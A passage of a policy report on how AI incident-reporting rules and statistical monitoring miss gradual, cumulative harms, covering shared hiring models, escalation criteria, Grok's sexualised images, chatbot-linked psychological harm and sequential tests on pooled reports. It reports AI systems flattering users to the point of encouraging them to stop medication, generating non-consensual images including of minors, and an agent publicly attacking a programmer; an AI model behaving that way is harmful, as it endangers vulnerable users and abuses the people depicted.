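| Victim | An applicant who knows only her own results | Young people who cannot tell which jobs they would have got | Readers in general |
| Revealing figure | Share of applicants rejected everywhere, compared with the share expected by chance | Young people's employment in exposed jobs, compared with less exposed jobs | Average similarity between texts, compared with texts written without AI |

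Repeated rejection comes closest to fitting the form, particularly if all the employers use one model, because a reporter can then name its vendor. The reporter can even say what each employer contributed. If one of the ten employers in the first example went back to judging applicants independently, while still rejecting 30 per cent, the number of people rejected everywhere would fall from 300,000 to 90,000. A second employer doing the same would reduce it to 27,000. Each employer's use of the shared model therefore makes a large difference, yet none of them has done anything wrong by rejecting three applicants in ten, so it is hard to decide who should answer for the harm.

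The loss of first jobs is hard to attribute to individual firms. If one firm among thousands resumed hiring trainees, the national figures would not visibly change. Similarly, changing one chatbot among many would not visibly change how people write. Someone filing a report could name every firm or every product, but the report would then describe the economy rather than a specific incident.

Incident systems also do not collect the data needed for the figures in the last row. US employers with at least 100 staff report workforce figures to the government each year, but Bommasani and colleagues explain that these are aggregated and anonymous, so officials cannot follow an applicant from one employer to the next. Discrimination law does not cover everyone the software keeps rejecting, because they may share no protected characteristic. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their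 investigative powers to obtain vendors' records or, where privacy rules prevent this, track how long people spend looking for work.

Combining records across positions can also hide discrimination. US regulators usually look more closely when a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. Across all positions, pymetrics' software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants, well within that limit. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, about 11 per cent of positions failed this test for Black applicants. An agency would therefore need to check positions separately to find discrimination, as well as link their records to find applicants who are repeatedly rejected.

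### Compared with what?

Some of these changes also have benefits, so calling them harms requires a baseline and a judgement about whose losses matter. The payroll data support three different figures for young workers. Their employment in exposed jobs is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs, and 11 per cent below its level in November 2022. Across all occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 per cent, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. A regulator who saw only the last figure would probably do nothing.

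Other people may have gained over the same period, as employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the exposed jobs grew by about 10 per cent. If remote work is the main cause, the benefits are easier to see. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate that the average worker would give up 8 per cent of their wages for the option of working from home. They also consider this explanation more hopeful, because managers can learn to train people remotely. A report that wrongly named AI as the cause could lead a government to restrict software when young workers needed better supervision.

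The right baseline for repeated rejection depends on why the models agree. An applicant is not wronged if ten employers reject her because she lacks a licence the job requires, but she is if they reject her because all their models mark down people who graduated in the 1990s. The share of applicants rejected everywhere would be the same in both cases, so an investigator would have to compare applicants with similar qualifications to distinguish the two cases.

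Each pupil wrote a better story with the chatbot, but the class's collection was duller. Two teachers could accept every mark and similarity score and still disagree about whether the chatbot had done any harm, so more data could not settle the question.

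## What happened when reporting rules were tested on gradual harms?

In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) asked when an AI incident in one country should bring in other governments. They found no working criteria for this, so they wrote their own, drawing on the EU AI Act, the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and the incident rules of other industries. They then applied these criteria to ten documented cases, two of which involved harm from many small contributions, and noted where the results seemed wrong.

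### Eight criteria and three outcomes

The criteria form a flowchart with three possible outcomes. "Escalate" calls for an international response, "alert" for sharing information or offering help, and "discard" for neither. The table shows the path each of the two cumulative cases took, according to the team's summary of results.

| Criterion | Grok's sexualised images | Psychological harm from chatbots |
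|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause: did AI contribute? | Yes, high confidence | Yes, medium confidence |
| 2. Scope: do the rules cover this use of AI? | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Emergency: did AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone take a dangerous model's weights, or did the developer lose control? | No | No |
| 4. Pattern: do other incidents share its cause? | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Severity: is the harm of a recognised kind, and is it severe? | Recognised, level 3 | Recognised, level 4 |
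| 6. Borders: does its spread require an international response? | Yes, escalate | Yes, escalate |
| 7. Permanence: does irreversible harm affect other countries? | Yes, as added support | Not needed |
| 8. Near miss: did a narrow escape reveal weak safeguards? | Not needed | Not needed |

The pattern check matters most for cumulative harms. Incidents can be related by a technical cause, such as the same model or training data, by a capability, such as several models' tendency to flatter users, or by a context, such as how people use companion chatbots. If a related incident happened recently enough, the assessor adds up the harm and judges the whole cluster as one incident. The time limit is about 30 days for a technical cause, 60 for a context and 90 for a capability, because patterns across companies take longer to notice.

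For the severity check, the assessor rates each of ten kinds of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The list includes physical harm, financial loss and privacy, but not psychological harm. A rating of 4 for any one kind is enough to escalate the case. If every rating is lower, the assessor moves on to the border check and escalates the case when harm is confirmed in two or more countries.

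### The ten cases

The team escalated five cases. Two are in the table, and the other three were a state-sponsored group's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to spy on critical infrastructure; an influence campaign by Russian military intelligence; and a related effort to plant disinformation in AI training data. Two cases received alerts. In one, security researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and in the other, an AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code. The team discarded cases involving an alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed use of AI, the Israeli military's targeting software, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

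The team also varied details of the cases to see when the outcome would change. For example, if AI had helped to make the ricin, that case would have been escalated at the emergency check.

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI had an identifiable role. The Russian campaign exposed a weakness in the pattern check. Investigators linked its incidents months or years after they happened, when the 30- to 90-day windows could have already closed, and the framework has no way to reopen them. The team still treated the incidents as a cluster. A gradual harm would face the same problem if its cases were discovered far apart in time.

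### How many images did Grok make?

In late December 2025, users of the social network X increasingly asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photos those people had posted. Gomez and colleagues report that thousands of users, acting without coordination, produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak.

That figure matches a count by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Oh examined the images that Grok's account posted on X over 24 hours and classed about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or "nudifying". The Star's longer version of the story, *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), dates the count to 5 and 6 January and adds that the other top five websites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

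The figure of 6,700 an hour is therefore an average for one day, or about 160,000 images, and that was probably not the busiest day. Firstpost, a news site, reports an analysis by the forensics firm Peryton Intelligence in which use of the feature peaked on 2 January at nearly 200,000 requests, or roughly 8,000 an hour. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), gives about 3 million images between 29 December and 9 January, an average of more than 10,000 an hour. These figures can't all count the same thing, because the OECD's daily average is higher than Peryton's busiest day. One request may have produced several images, or the analysts may have used different definitions. Even the lowest count is very large, so the uncertainty hardly affects the case for escalating.

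The published summary from AI Forensics, a non-profit whose work the study cites, gives proportions, so it does not settle the hourly rate. For *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found that 53 per cent showed people in minimal clothing and 2 per cent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Gomez and colleagues credit AI Forensics with a much worse finding, that nearly 10 per cent of the content it recovered showed minors in sexual activities. They may have been referring to other material, since AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that people could make far more explicit images on Grok's own website and app than on X.

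The abuse was also less evenly spread than "thousands of uncoordinated users" suggests. CIR's *Grok’d*, which analyses data from X for 7 January, attributes substantial shares of it to prolific posters. Suspending their accounts would have stopped some of the harm, whereas there are no prolific posters to suspend when a million people contribute equally.

The harm in the Grok case was cumulative, because it came from a vast number of separate images, but it was hardly gradual. It surged within weeks and involved one company's product. AI Forensics found that by 13 and 14 January, the share of images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent. Both the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database recorded the case. Systems designed for events can evidently handle many small harms if they arise suddenly and from one source.

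A system that considered each image separately might still have missed the case. Gomez and colleagues think a single image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, which on its own would justify only monitoring. Each victim may have been in only one country, but clustering the images produced a case with victims in many countries. The team's best evidence for the cross-border check was that regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations. An escalation based on those investigations would have come too late to serve as an early warning. It might still have helped to coordinate a response, because the tool was still operating in the United States with limited government intervention, as Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January.

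### A harm with no triggering event

The chatbot case is much closer to the slow harms that incident forms are poorly suited to. The team relied on reports of deaths, hospitalisations and divorces, and on OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 people a week showed warning signs such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT.

The first difficulty was establishing cause. Gomez and colleagues could not tell whether any one person would have come to harm without the chatbot, so they recorded only medium confidence that AI had contributed. They suggest also comparing the rate of harm with a baseline, as epidemiologists do.

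At the pattern check, the team grouped the reports because several models flattered users or reinforced their emotions, and people used companion chatbots in similar ways. As with Grok, the team escalated the case only after assessing the reports as a cluster. One user's emotional dependence would not have counted as severe by itself, though a suicide linked to a chatbot might have.

It was also hard to check whether the harm crossed borders, because OpenAI's estimate was a worldwide total with no breakdown by country, and the lawsuits, hospitalisations and clinical reports came mostly from the United States. The team inferred that the harm crossed borders because the products did, and they escalated the case because the deaths were irreversible.

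An assessor could draw the same inference about almost any continuing harm from a globally available chatbot. Once someone has identified such a standing condition, it will meet the border check at every reassessment. Gomez and colleagues recognise that if governments treat the condition as a permanent emergency, escalation loses its meaning, but if they stop responding to it, they may not notice when it gets worse.

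The pattern check also needs incidents to group together, and in this case journalists, lawyers and doctors had supplied some. If a million people had merely become lonelier, there might have been no incidents to put into the flowchart or group together.

### Did either harm count as severe?

The study gives inconsistent answers about whether clustering made these harms severe enough to escalate.

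| Part of the study | Grok's images | Psychological harm from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Observations about cumulative harm | The severity check caught the case after clustering | No result given |
| Observations about severity scales | Level 3 for several kinds of harm, escalated because of borders | The same |
| Discussion of patterns | Level 4 to 5 in aggregate | No level given |
| Summary of results | Level 3 in aggregate | Level 4 in aggregate |

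Part of the confusion may come from two ways of adding up harm. The framework lets an assessor combine a million privacy violations into one large privacy violation, but it has no method for combining a level 3 for privacy with a level 3 for human rights. A reader might reasonably think the Grok case was severe overall even though no single kind of harm reached level 4.

That doesn't explain the level 4 for chatbots in the summary of results. Under the framework's rule, a 4 should have led to immediate escalation without a border check. The summary cites deaths and hospitalisations to support the rating, so the team may have been considering physical harm there and distress or dependence elsewhere.

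The lower ratings are more convincing because the team explains how it reached them. The scale describes level 4 in terms of tangible outcomes, which leaves out distress, loss of dignity and dependence. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the severity criterion is "essentially non-functional" for large-scale manipulation and psychological harm. The criterion also didn't account for the children among Grok's victims, although the law treats sexual images of children very differently from those of adults.

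Legislators could not fix a reporting law just by telling companies to add related incidents together, because clustering alone did not make the harms severe. Under a law that counts only deaths and monetary losses, a million cases of emotional dependence would still add up to nothing reportable. The law would also need a way to measure how severe the dependence is.

Combining ratings across kinds of harm would be simpler, but it could easily count the same injury several times. A fake nude can be toxic content, a breach of someone's rights and an invasion of privacy, so it would get three ratings, while losing $50,000 to fraud might get only one. The total would then depend partly on how finely the list divides kinds of harm.

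### Four ways the rules miss incidents

The longer version of the study attributes missed or misclassified incidents to three features of current rules. A shorter workshop version, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, adds a fourth feature.

Most reporting duties begin only after harm is confirmed. An AI company may know that someone has stolen its model but not what the thief does with it. Similarly, a chatbot company can see a user's conversations, but usually only a family or doctor sees the breakdown that follows. Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be mandatory because the companies with the earliest evidence have the least incentive to share it. They would also require action on threats such as stolen weights before any harm occurs. This requirement would help less with slow harms, which people often notice only after the damage has begun.

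The rules also apply to each incident separately, and neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires anyone to add related incidents together. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company that reports a serious incident must include any connected patterns from its monitoring, but a pattern by itself doesn't require a report. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, does require financial firms to check every month for incidents with the same apparent cause. If those incidents together meet the criteria for a major incident within six months, they count as one. This approach could work for cumulative harms from AI if companies recorded the small incidents.

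To apply the AI Act's outcome (c), on fundamental rights, a company would have to list every relevant obligation in EU law, decide what would breach each one and work out how a breach would appear in its data. Gomez and colleagues want measurable substitutes agreed in advance, because assessors may be short of time. That matters when a cyberattack is spreading, but less when discrimination has taken three years to appear and lawyers can take another month. Vague wording can also help with slow harms. The hiring tool that deprived older applicants of 2,000 interviews was probably reportable because outcome (c) sets no minimum loss. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that purely numerical thresholds could exclude harms that the law covers, and that such thresholds suit easily counted harms better than diffuse ones.

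Finally, the rules treat ongoing conditions as events. This diagnosis fits emotional dependence much better than Grok's images, which had a fairly clear beginning. The study proposes responding when a harm changes abnormally, rather than whenever it exists.

### Data, definitions and triggers

Gomez and colleagues argue that better reporting triggers won't work without data about the harm and definitions of what to count. If a regulator required a report whenever emotional dependence on a chatbot doubled, companies would first have to agree whether dependence meant hours of use, distress when the service was down, or something a doctor could diagnose. They would then have to measure it regularly. Otherwise, one company might report a doubling while another with the same users reported nothing.

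The workshop version warns that rules written before this groundwork is done may look complete but be impossible to apply. The groundwork need not all come first, though. Researchers often improve a definition by trying it on data, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures using their own definitions. The longer version allows for this by recommending interim triggers based on what developers can already observe.

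Some of the necessary data is held outside AI companies. Three of the four incidents in the Russian cluster left no meaningful trace in any developer's systems, so pooling every AI company's logs would not have revealed the connection. People found it through intelligence work, journalism and audits of chatbots' answers. Psychological harm poses a similar problem, because hospital staff may know that a patient had a breakdown without knowing that she had spent months talking to a chatbot.

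### How much can ten cases establish?

The study tested the team's own criteria, not the EU's or California's. The team's framework is for deciding whether other governments should become involved, while the AI Act and SB 53 set out when a company must tell an authority. A company might have to report an incident that needs no international response, so an "alert" or "discard" result in this test doesn't show that either law would miss the case.

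The study's claims about those laws come from reading them. That is enough to support some claims, such as the claim that SB 53 has no rule for combining small incidents. But for California's reporting duty, the study mistakenly cites the definition of a critical safety incident in the law's whistleblower protections instead of the one that applies to reporting. The mistake makes little difference to gradual harms, which neither definition covers well.

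The proportion of cases that escalated cannot show how often the laws miss incidents, because the team chose the cases to cover many kinds of risk and to test difficult boundaries. Two of the ten cases also overlap, since the planting of disinformation in training data was part of the wider Russian campaign. The test could not include harms that nobody had noticed, because the flowchart starts after somebody has detected an incident. Nearly all the cases already had entries in the AI Incident Database.

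The outcomes also depended heavily on judgement. Under the framework's written rules, no use of AI is excluded, yet the team discarded the Israeli targeting software because it was military. In the Moltbook case, researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses, whose owners very probably lived in more than one country. The team recorded harm to privacy but answered no when checking whether the harm crossed borders. Another team could have escalated both cases under the same rules. Gomez and colleagues accept that different assessors might reach different decisions.

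The test also included no trivial harms, so it could not reveal false alarms. Suppose the online grocer's pricing software overcharged one customer in France and another in Belgium by twenty cents each. Financial loss is on the list of harms, and the severity would be negligible, so the case would go on to the border check. Confirmed harm in two countries is enough to meet that check, so a total loss of forty cents would warrant an international response under the framework as written. The escalation of both cumulative cases is therefore weak evidence that the criteria can tell a serious slow harm from a minor one.

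Gomez and colleagues recommend exercises in which policymakers, developers and members of the public work through real incidents together. Such exercises would be more informative if several groups assessed the same cases separately and if the cases included a few losses of forty cents.

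## Can many individual reports be combined to reveal a pattern?

Gomez and colleagues used judgement to decide which reports of psychological harm belonged together and how serious they were in total. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai and colleagues propose a statistical rule for a narrower task. It tests whether any group of people submits more reports about one system, such as a lender's software or a vaccine, than its share of the system's users would predict. Each report records one person's bad experience, so the method doesn't depend on journalists finding that experience newsworthy.

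### A group's share of the reports

The bank described earlier refuses half of its well-qualified mortgage applicants from one district and 5 per cent of those from elsewhere. If 1,000 of its 10,000 well-qualified applicants live in the district, it refuses 500 people there and 450 elsewhere. Suppose one in ten of those refused complains. Then 50 of the 95 complaints, or 53 per cent, come from the district, although only 10 per cent of the applicants live there.

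The test flags a group when its share of reports is more than β times its share of all users. In this example, the district's share of complaints is 5.3 times its share of applicants, so the test would flag it at a β of 2 or 5, given enough complaints. At a β of 1, the test would flag any over-representation. Higher values allow for the possibility that some groups complain more readily.

Whoever runs the test has to define the groups in advance and know each group's share of users. The groups can overlap, so the same person can count as a woman, as someone over 65, and as a woman over 65.

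### Checking after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and the sooner someone notices a pattern the better. But an ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. Someone who repeats it after every report gets a new chance of a false alarm each time, and will eventually get one even if nothing is wrong. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however long the monitoring lasts. The procedure has four steps:

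1. List the groups and their shares of all users, and choose β and the acceptable chance of a false alarm (10 per cent in the paper's experiments).
2. When a report arrives, update a running score for every group.
3. Compare each score with a threshold.
4. Flag any group whose score has passed the threshold, then stop or keep monitoring the others.

Dai and colleagues try three versions. In two of them, the strict count and the approximate count, the score is the number of reports from the group. The threshold is the number expected if the group's share of reports were exactly β times its share of users, plus a margin for chance. The strict count uses a margin wide enough to be valid for any number of reports. The approximate count uses a narrower margin that is reliable only once there are many reports, so it cannot raise an alarm until a minimum number have arrived.

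The third version works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets part of the money that each new report will come from a particular group, at odds that would be fair if the group's share of reports were exactly β times its share of users. If the true share is no higher than that, the gambler cannot expect to profit, and the chance of ever turning the $1 into $290 is at most 1 in 290. Reaching $290 is therefore strong evidence that the group is over-represented.

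The $290 figure comes from correcting for testing many groups. Any of the 29 groups could produce a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 10 per cent chance of a false alarm equally among them, leaving each with 1 in 290. This correction can make real effects much harder to detect in an ordinary study, but here it delayed the alarm only slightly.

### From reports to risk

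A group might be over-represented because the system harms its members more often or because they report more readily. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues define a group's relative risk as its rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. They also define a report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports a group submits, mistaken ones included, for each case of harm it suffers. The link between them takes three lines:

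- A group's share of reports divided by its share of users equals its reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate.
- A reporting rate equals the rate of harm multiplied by the report-to-incidence ratio.
- So a group's over-representation equals its relative risk multiplied by its report-to-incidence ratio, with that ratio measured against the average.

If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, and its members submit at most b times as many reports per case of harm as the average user, their relative risk of harm is at least β/b. Suppose 10 per cent of users supply 17.5 per cent of the reports, so β is 1.75. If they submit at most 25 per cent more reports per case of harm than the average user, their relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, which means the system harms them at least 40 per cent more often than average.

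The weak point is b, which the reports alone cannot reveal because they contain no information about people who were harmed but did not report it. If b were 2, the same 17.5 per cent would be compatible with a below-average risk.

A second formula gives a minimum for the group's actual rate of harm, (β − f)/(t − f). Here t is the reporting rate among members who suffered the harm and f is the rate among those who did not, each divided by the average reporting rate for all users. If β = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, at least half the group must have suffered the harm. Both t and f are as hard to measure as b, but the formula shows that if β is higher than f, some of the reports must be genuine.

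### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

Dai and colleagues tried the test on a harm that researchers had already confirmed. COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. The US government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. They took the COVID-19 vaccine reports in VAERS that mentioned myocarditis, divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and ran the tests in the order the reports arrived. They set β at 2, assuming that no group would submit mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate.

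| Version of the test | Men aged 18–29, β = 2 | Men aged 18–29, β = 3 | Boys aged 12–17, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate count | 34 reports (22 February 2021) | 70 reports (30 March) | 256 reports (10 May) |
| Strict count | 69 reports (28 March) | 111 reports (20 April) | 530 reports (30 May) |
| Betting | 61 reports (23 March) | 80 reports (5 April) | 241 reports (8 May) |

All three versions flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. They flagged boys later, at least partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until 10 May. The studies that established the pattern used far more reports and appeared months afterwards.

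The actual order of the reports seems to have helped detection. When the team shuffled the reports 100 times, the approximate count flagged some group within the first 100 reports every time. The betting version did so in about 80 of the shuffles, and the strict count in only about 20.

Dai and colleagues did the analysis retrospectively, knowing which condition to look for. They suggest that doctors' accounts of individual cases in early 2021 could have prompted a real monitor to examine myocarditis. Without that clue, a monitor could have watched many conditions at once. Tracking 500 conditions in 29 groups would require 14,500 tests, and the gambler would have to reach $145,000 instead of $290. Because winnings compound, that would take only about twice as many myocarditis reports, so the monitor would still have raised the alarm, but later.

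The over-representation of young men in the reports does not show that the vaccine caused the illness, either. Myocarditis is more common in young men even without vaccination, so they would probably have been over-represented even if the vaccine had been harmless. To establish the cause, researchers had to compare the number of cases with the number they would expect in unvaccinated people of the same age and sex.

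### Refused mortgages

The mortgage experiment simulated complaints about real mortgage decisions. Journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities in US mortgage approvals in 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues took data on about 183,000 applicants to three large lenders and sorted them into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant's debts were low enough relative to income to be labelled "healthy" in the data.

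They then simulated three patterns of reporting. In the first, 90 per cent of refused applicants with healthy finances complained, but only 10 per cent of those who were struggling did. In the second, everyone who was refused complained. The third reversed the percentages in the first, so most complaints came from people whom the lender had some reason to refuse. The table gives the betting version's average results over 100 random orderings.

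| Who complains most | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants who are struggling | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

As complaints became less reliable, the alarm came sooner and the flagged group was less severely harmed. A modest rise in β also increased the number of reports needed more than tenfold. At a β of 1.8, the strict count never raised an alarm within 40,000 reports under the first pattern.

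The flagged groups did face a higher risk, but the β/b formula did not guarantee this. Under the third pattern, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average, so a β of 1.8 guaranteed only a relative risk of at least 0.67. The test still worked, probably because lenders who refused a group more often overall also refused its financially healthy members more often. It failed in one set of runs, in which the approximate count at a β of 1.6 flagged groups with an average relative risk of only 1.05. Dai and colleagues do not explain this result, which is odd because the same version did much better at both 1.4 and 1.8.

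Small disparities are much harder to find. The CV-screening tool discussed earlier rejected 82 per cent of older applicants and would have rejected 80 per cent if it had been fair. If equal numbers of older and younger people applied and everyone was equally likely to report a rejection, older applicants would submit 50.6 per cent of the reports. Distinguishing that from half would take tens of thousands of reports. Even then, fair software would produce the same figure if older applicants were 2 or 3 per cent more likely to complain. The test is far better suited to the bank that refuses half of one district than to the hiring tool, although the hiring tool may harm more people, and more seriously.

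Small groups are also at a disadvantage. If a system harms two groups to the same degree, the test will usually flag the larger one first. The mortgage experiment left out any group with less than 0.1 per cent of applicants.

### Harm that falls on everyone alike

Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, 30 per cent of them under 25. In its first year it harms one user in 10,000, whatever their age, and one in ten of those people reports it. That produces 100 reports, 30 of them from users under 25. An update then makes harm a hundred times more common in every age group. There are now 10,000 reports, 3,000 of them from users under 25.

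Younger users submit 30 per cent of the reports in both years, the same as their share of users. Every group's relative risk is 1, because its reporting rate is compared with an average that has risen just as much. The test would therefore flag nothing, however many reports arrived. It would miss the grocer's twenty-cent overcharges for the same reason, even if every customer complained.

Grouping reports differently can sometimes help. Dai and colleagues note that groups need not be demographic, and that sorting vaccine reports by batch could reveal a manufacturing fault. Sorting chatbot reports by software version would expose the harmful update in this example, provided some people were still using the old version. If dependence comes mainly from long conversations, people who spend hours a day with a chatbot would be over-represented among those who report dependence, but detecting this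 would require knowing how many such people there are.

Most existing monitoring systems avoid the problem by comparing reports of a condition with its historical rate. The paper's algorithms could also use that baseline, but the β/b formula would need a new derivation, because people may be more likely to report a condition this year than last. Publicity alone can cause a surge in reports, as it probably did with rofecoxib.

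### Comparing a topic with its own past

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied sequential tests of this second kind to a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The researchers collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 people from December 2022 to November 2025. Software sorted the posts into topics, and the test checked whether a topic's share of new posts had grown by more than 5 per cent over its past level.

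Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7 per cent of the total in January 2023 to 3.0 per cent in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6 per cent to a peak of 3.8 per cent in April 2025. Both shares began to climb around May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The test would have raised an alert about the therapy topic on 29 October 2024, about six months before complaints about an overly flattering update made GPT-4o's behaviour a public controversy.

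The rise affected the forum as a whole, so a comparison between groups could easily have missed it. But posts about therapy are not in themselves reports of harm, and a fifth of them described ChatGPT's positive effects, compared with 1.8 per cent of all posts. The alert would have been a reason to investigate how people were using the product, but it would not have shown that the product had hurt them.

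This analysis was also retrospective, and the alert depended on how well the software had learned the topic. With topics learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, the test never raised an alert about therapy. With topics relearned in April 2024, it did. A topic about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have triggered an alert around the same time, but probably no one would have thought gratitude worth monitoring.

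According to the paper's abstract, the alert came months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effect. This slightly overstates how early the alert was, because OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance as a possible risk in August 2024, as noted in the paper's appendix. The alert would still have added evidence that this kind of use was growing.

A public website now updates the analysis every day. This is probably the closest anyone has come to using these methods live on an AI product, but the site monitors forum posts, and the people who write them are not representative of ChatGPT's users. Nobody appears to have run the original test for over-represented groups on a live stream of reports about an AI system. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) write in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that they know of no public system in mainstream use that pools individual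 reports about AI in the way they recommend.

### Who reports, and what they can name

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied comments that one US hospital system collected from its doctors about software that writes up their appointments. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the software for 50,123 appointments. Of these doctors, 55 left a total of 467 written comments, and one doctor wrote 151 of them.

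After removing comments unrelated to safety, the team grouped the remaining 390 by subject. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned medication errors such as wrong doses. The second largest, with 67, concerned sleep medicine and seems to reflect one specialist's complaints. If that doctor were the only sleep specialist among the 470 users, the specialty would make up 0.2 per cent of users but 17 per cent of comments, about 80 times its share of users. No plausible allowance for b would account for a difference that large. Counting each doctor only once would reduce the distortion but leave only 55 people to analyse.

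The silence of the other 415 doctors is no evidence that the software worked well for them, because a doctor can correct a wrong dose in the notes without telling anyone. Still, the comments were useful even without a reliable error rate, because they revealed a kind of error that the hospital could investigate.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which cites VAERS as a precedent, explains that anyone setting up a reporting system must specify which events people should report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the results. Specifying the events is already difficult for slow harms. Doctors can recognise a wrong dose or diagnose myocarditis, but dependence on a chatbot still has no agreed definition. A pupil who is gradually losing the ability to write an essay may have nothing to report, because their homework keeps getting good marks.

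The test also requires a known population of users. The vaccine experiment had government figures for age and for sex but not for the two combined, so the team estimated the number of vaccinated young men by multiplying the two shares. Outsiders rarely know even that much about a chatbot's users. When many systems cause a harm together, it is unclear whose users to count. An applicant rejected by ten employers could file a report about each one, but the reports about any single employer might not look unusual.

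### From a pattern to a response

Dai, Raji and colleagues define aggregated individual reporting as a system in which people report their experiences with a particular product, someone combines the reports over time, and certain results lead to action. They include action because a pattern is of little use if nobody acts on it. The organisation in charge could be the product's developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity.

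Dai, Raji and colleagues contrast VAERS with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or new laws that resulted from those findings. VAERS staff look for reports that are unusually frequent for a given vaccine, and have discovered several side effects this way. Both databases contain individual reports, and they differ mostly in what their operators do with them.

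Social media can combine reports informally. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT so flattering that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread quickly on X, and OpenAI reversed the update after about a week. Around the same time, people on Reddit described partners and relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. These accounts reached national magazines but led to no comparable response at the time.

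Dai, Raji and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts on X made it obvious how many people shared the complaint, whereas Reddit threads and magazine features read as individual stories. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that OpenAI could undo an update in a day but had no such fix for delusions that developed over weeks. The flattery was also funny and easy to show in a screenshot, which is seldom true of gradual harms.

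Two projects did better by collecting data for a specific purpose. FairFare pooled ride-hailing drivers' pay records to show what drivers actually earned, which helped them organise and influenced legislation. Mozilla's RegretsReporter, a browser extension, gathered reports of YouTube videos that users regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

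A developer that runs a reporting system can fix its product at once, but it can also keep an embarrassing pattern to itself. An outsider has no reason to hide the results but usually depends on grants, and a slow harm may need monitoring for longer than a grant lasts. UberCheats, a browser extension that checked whether couriers had been underpaid, no longer exists. An open reporting system can also attract organised campaigns of false complaints, and a campaign by one group would look exactly like the over-representation that the test is meant to find.

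## What do prevalence and exposure figures show that incident counts do not?

Pooled reports leave out people who stay silent, and many people never mention what they tell a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry for months before she died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. The nearly 1,800 pages of conversations were discovered months later because a friend asked to see her laptop. In a survey of people aged 12 to 21 by the research organisation RAND, about 63 per cent of those who had used AI as a therapist had told nobody, according to TRT Haber's *Araştırma*, a Turkish news report.

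A chatbot's developer keeps users' conversations, at least for a while, so it can estimate prevalence without waiting for anyone to complain. Prevalence is the share of users or conversations that show a problem in a given period.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published three such estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* in October 2025. The first three columns below come from that publication. The last column multiplies the weekly shares by the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

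| Sign in the conversation | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
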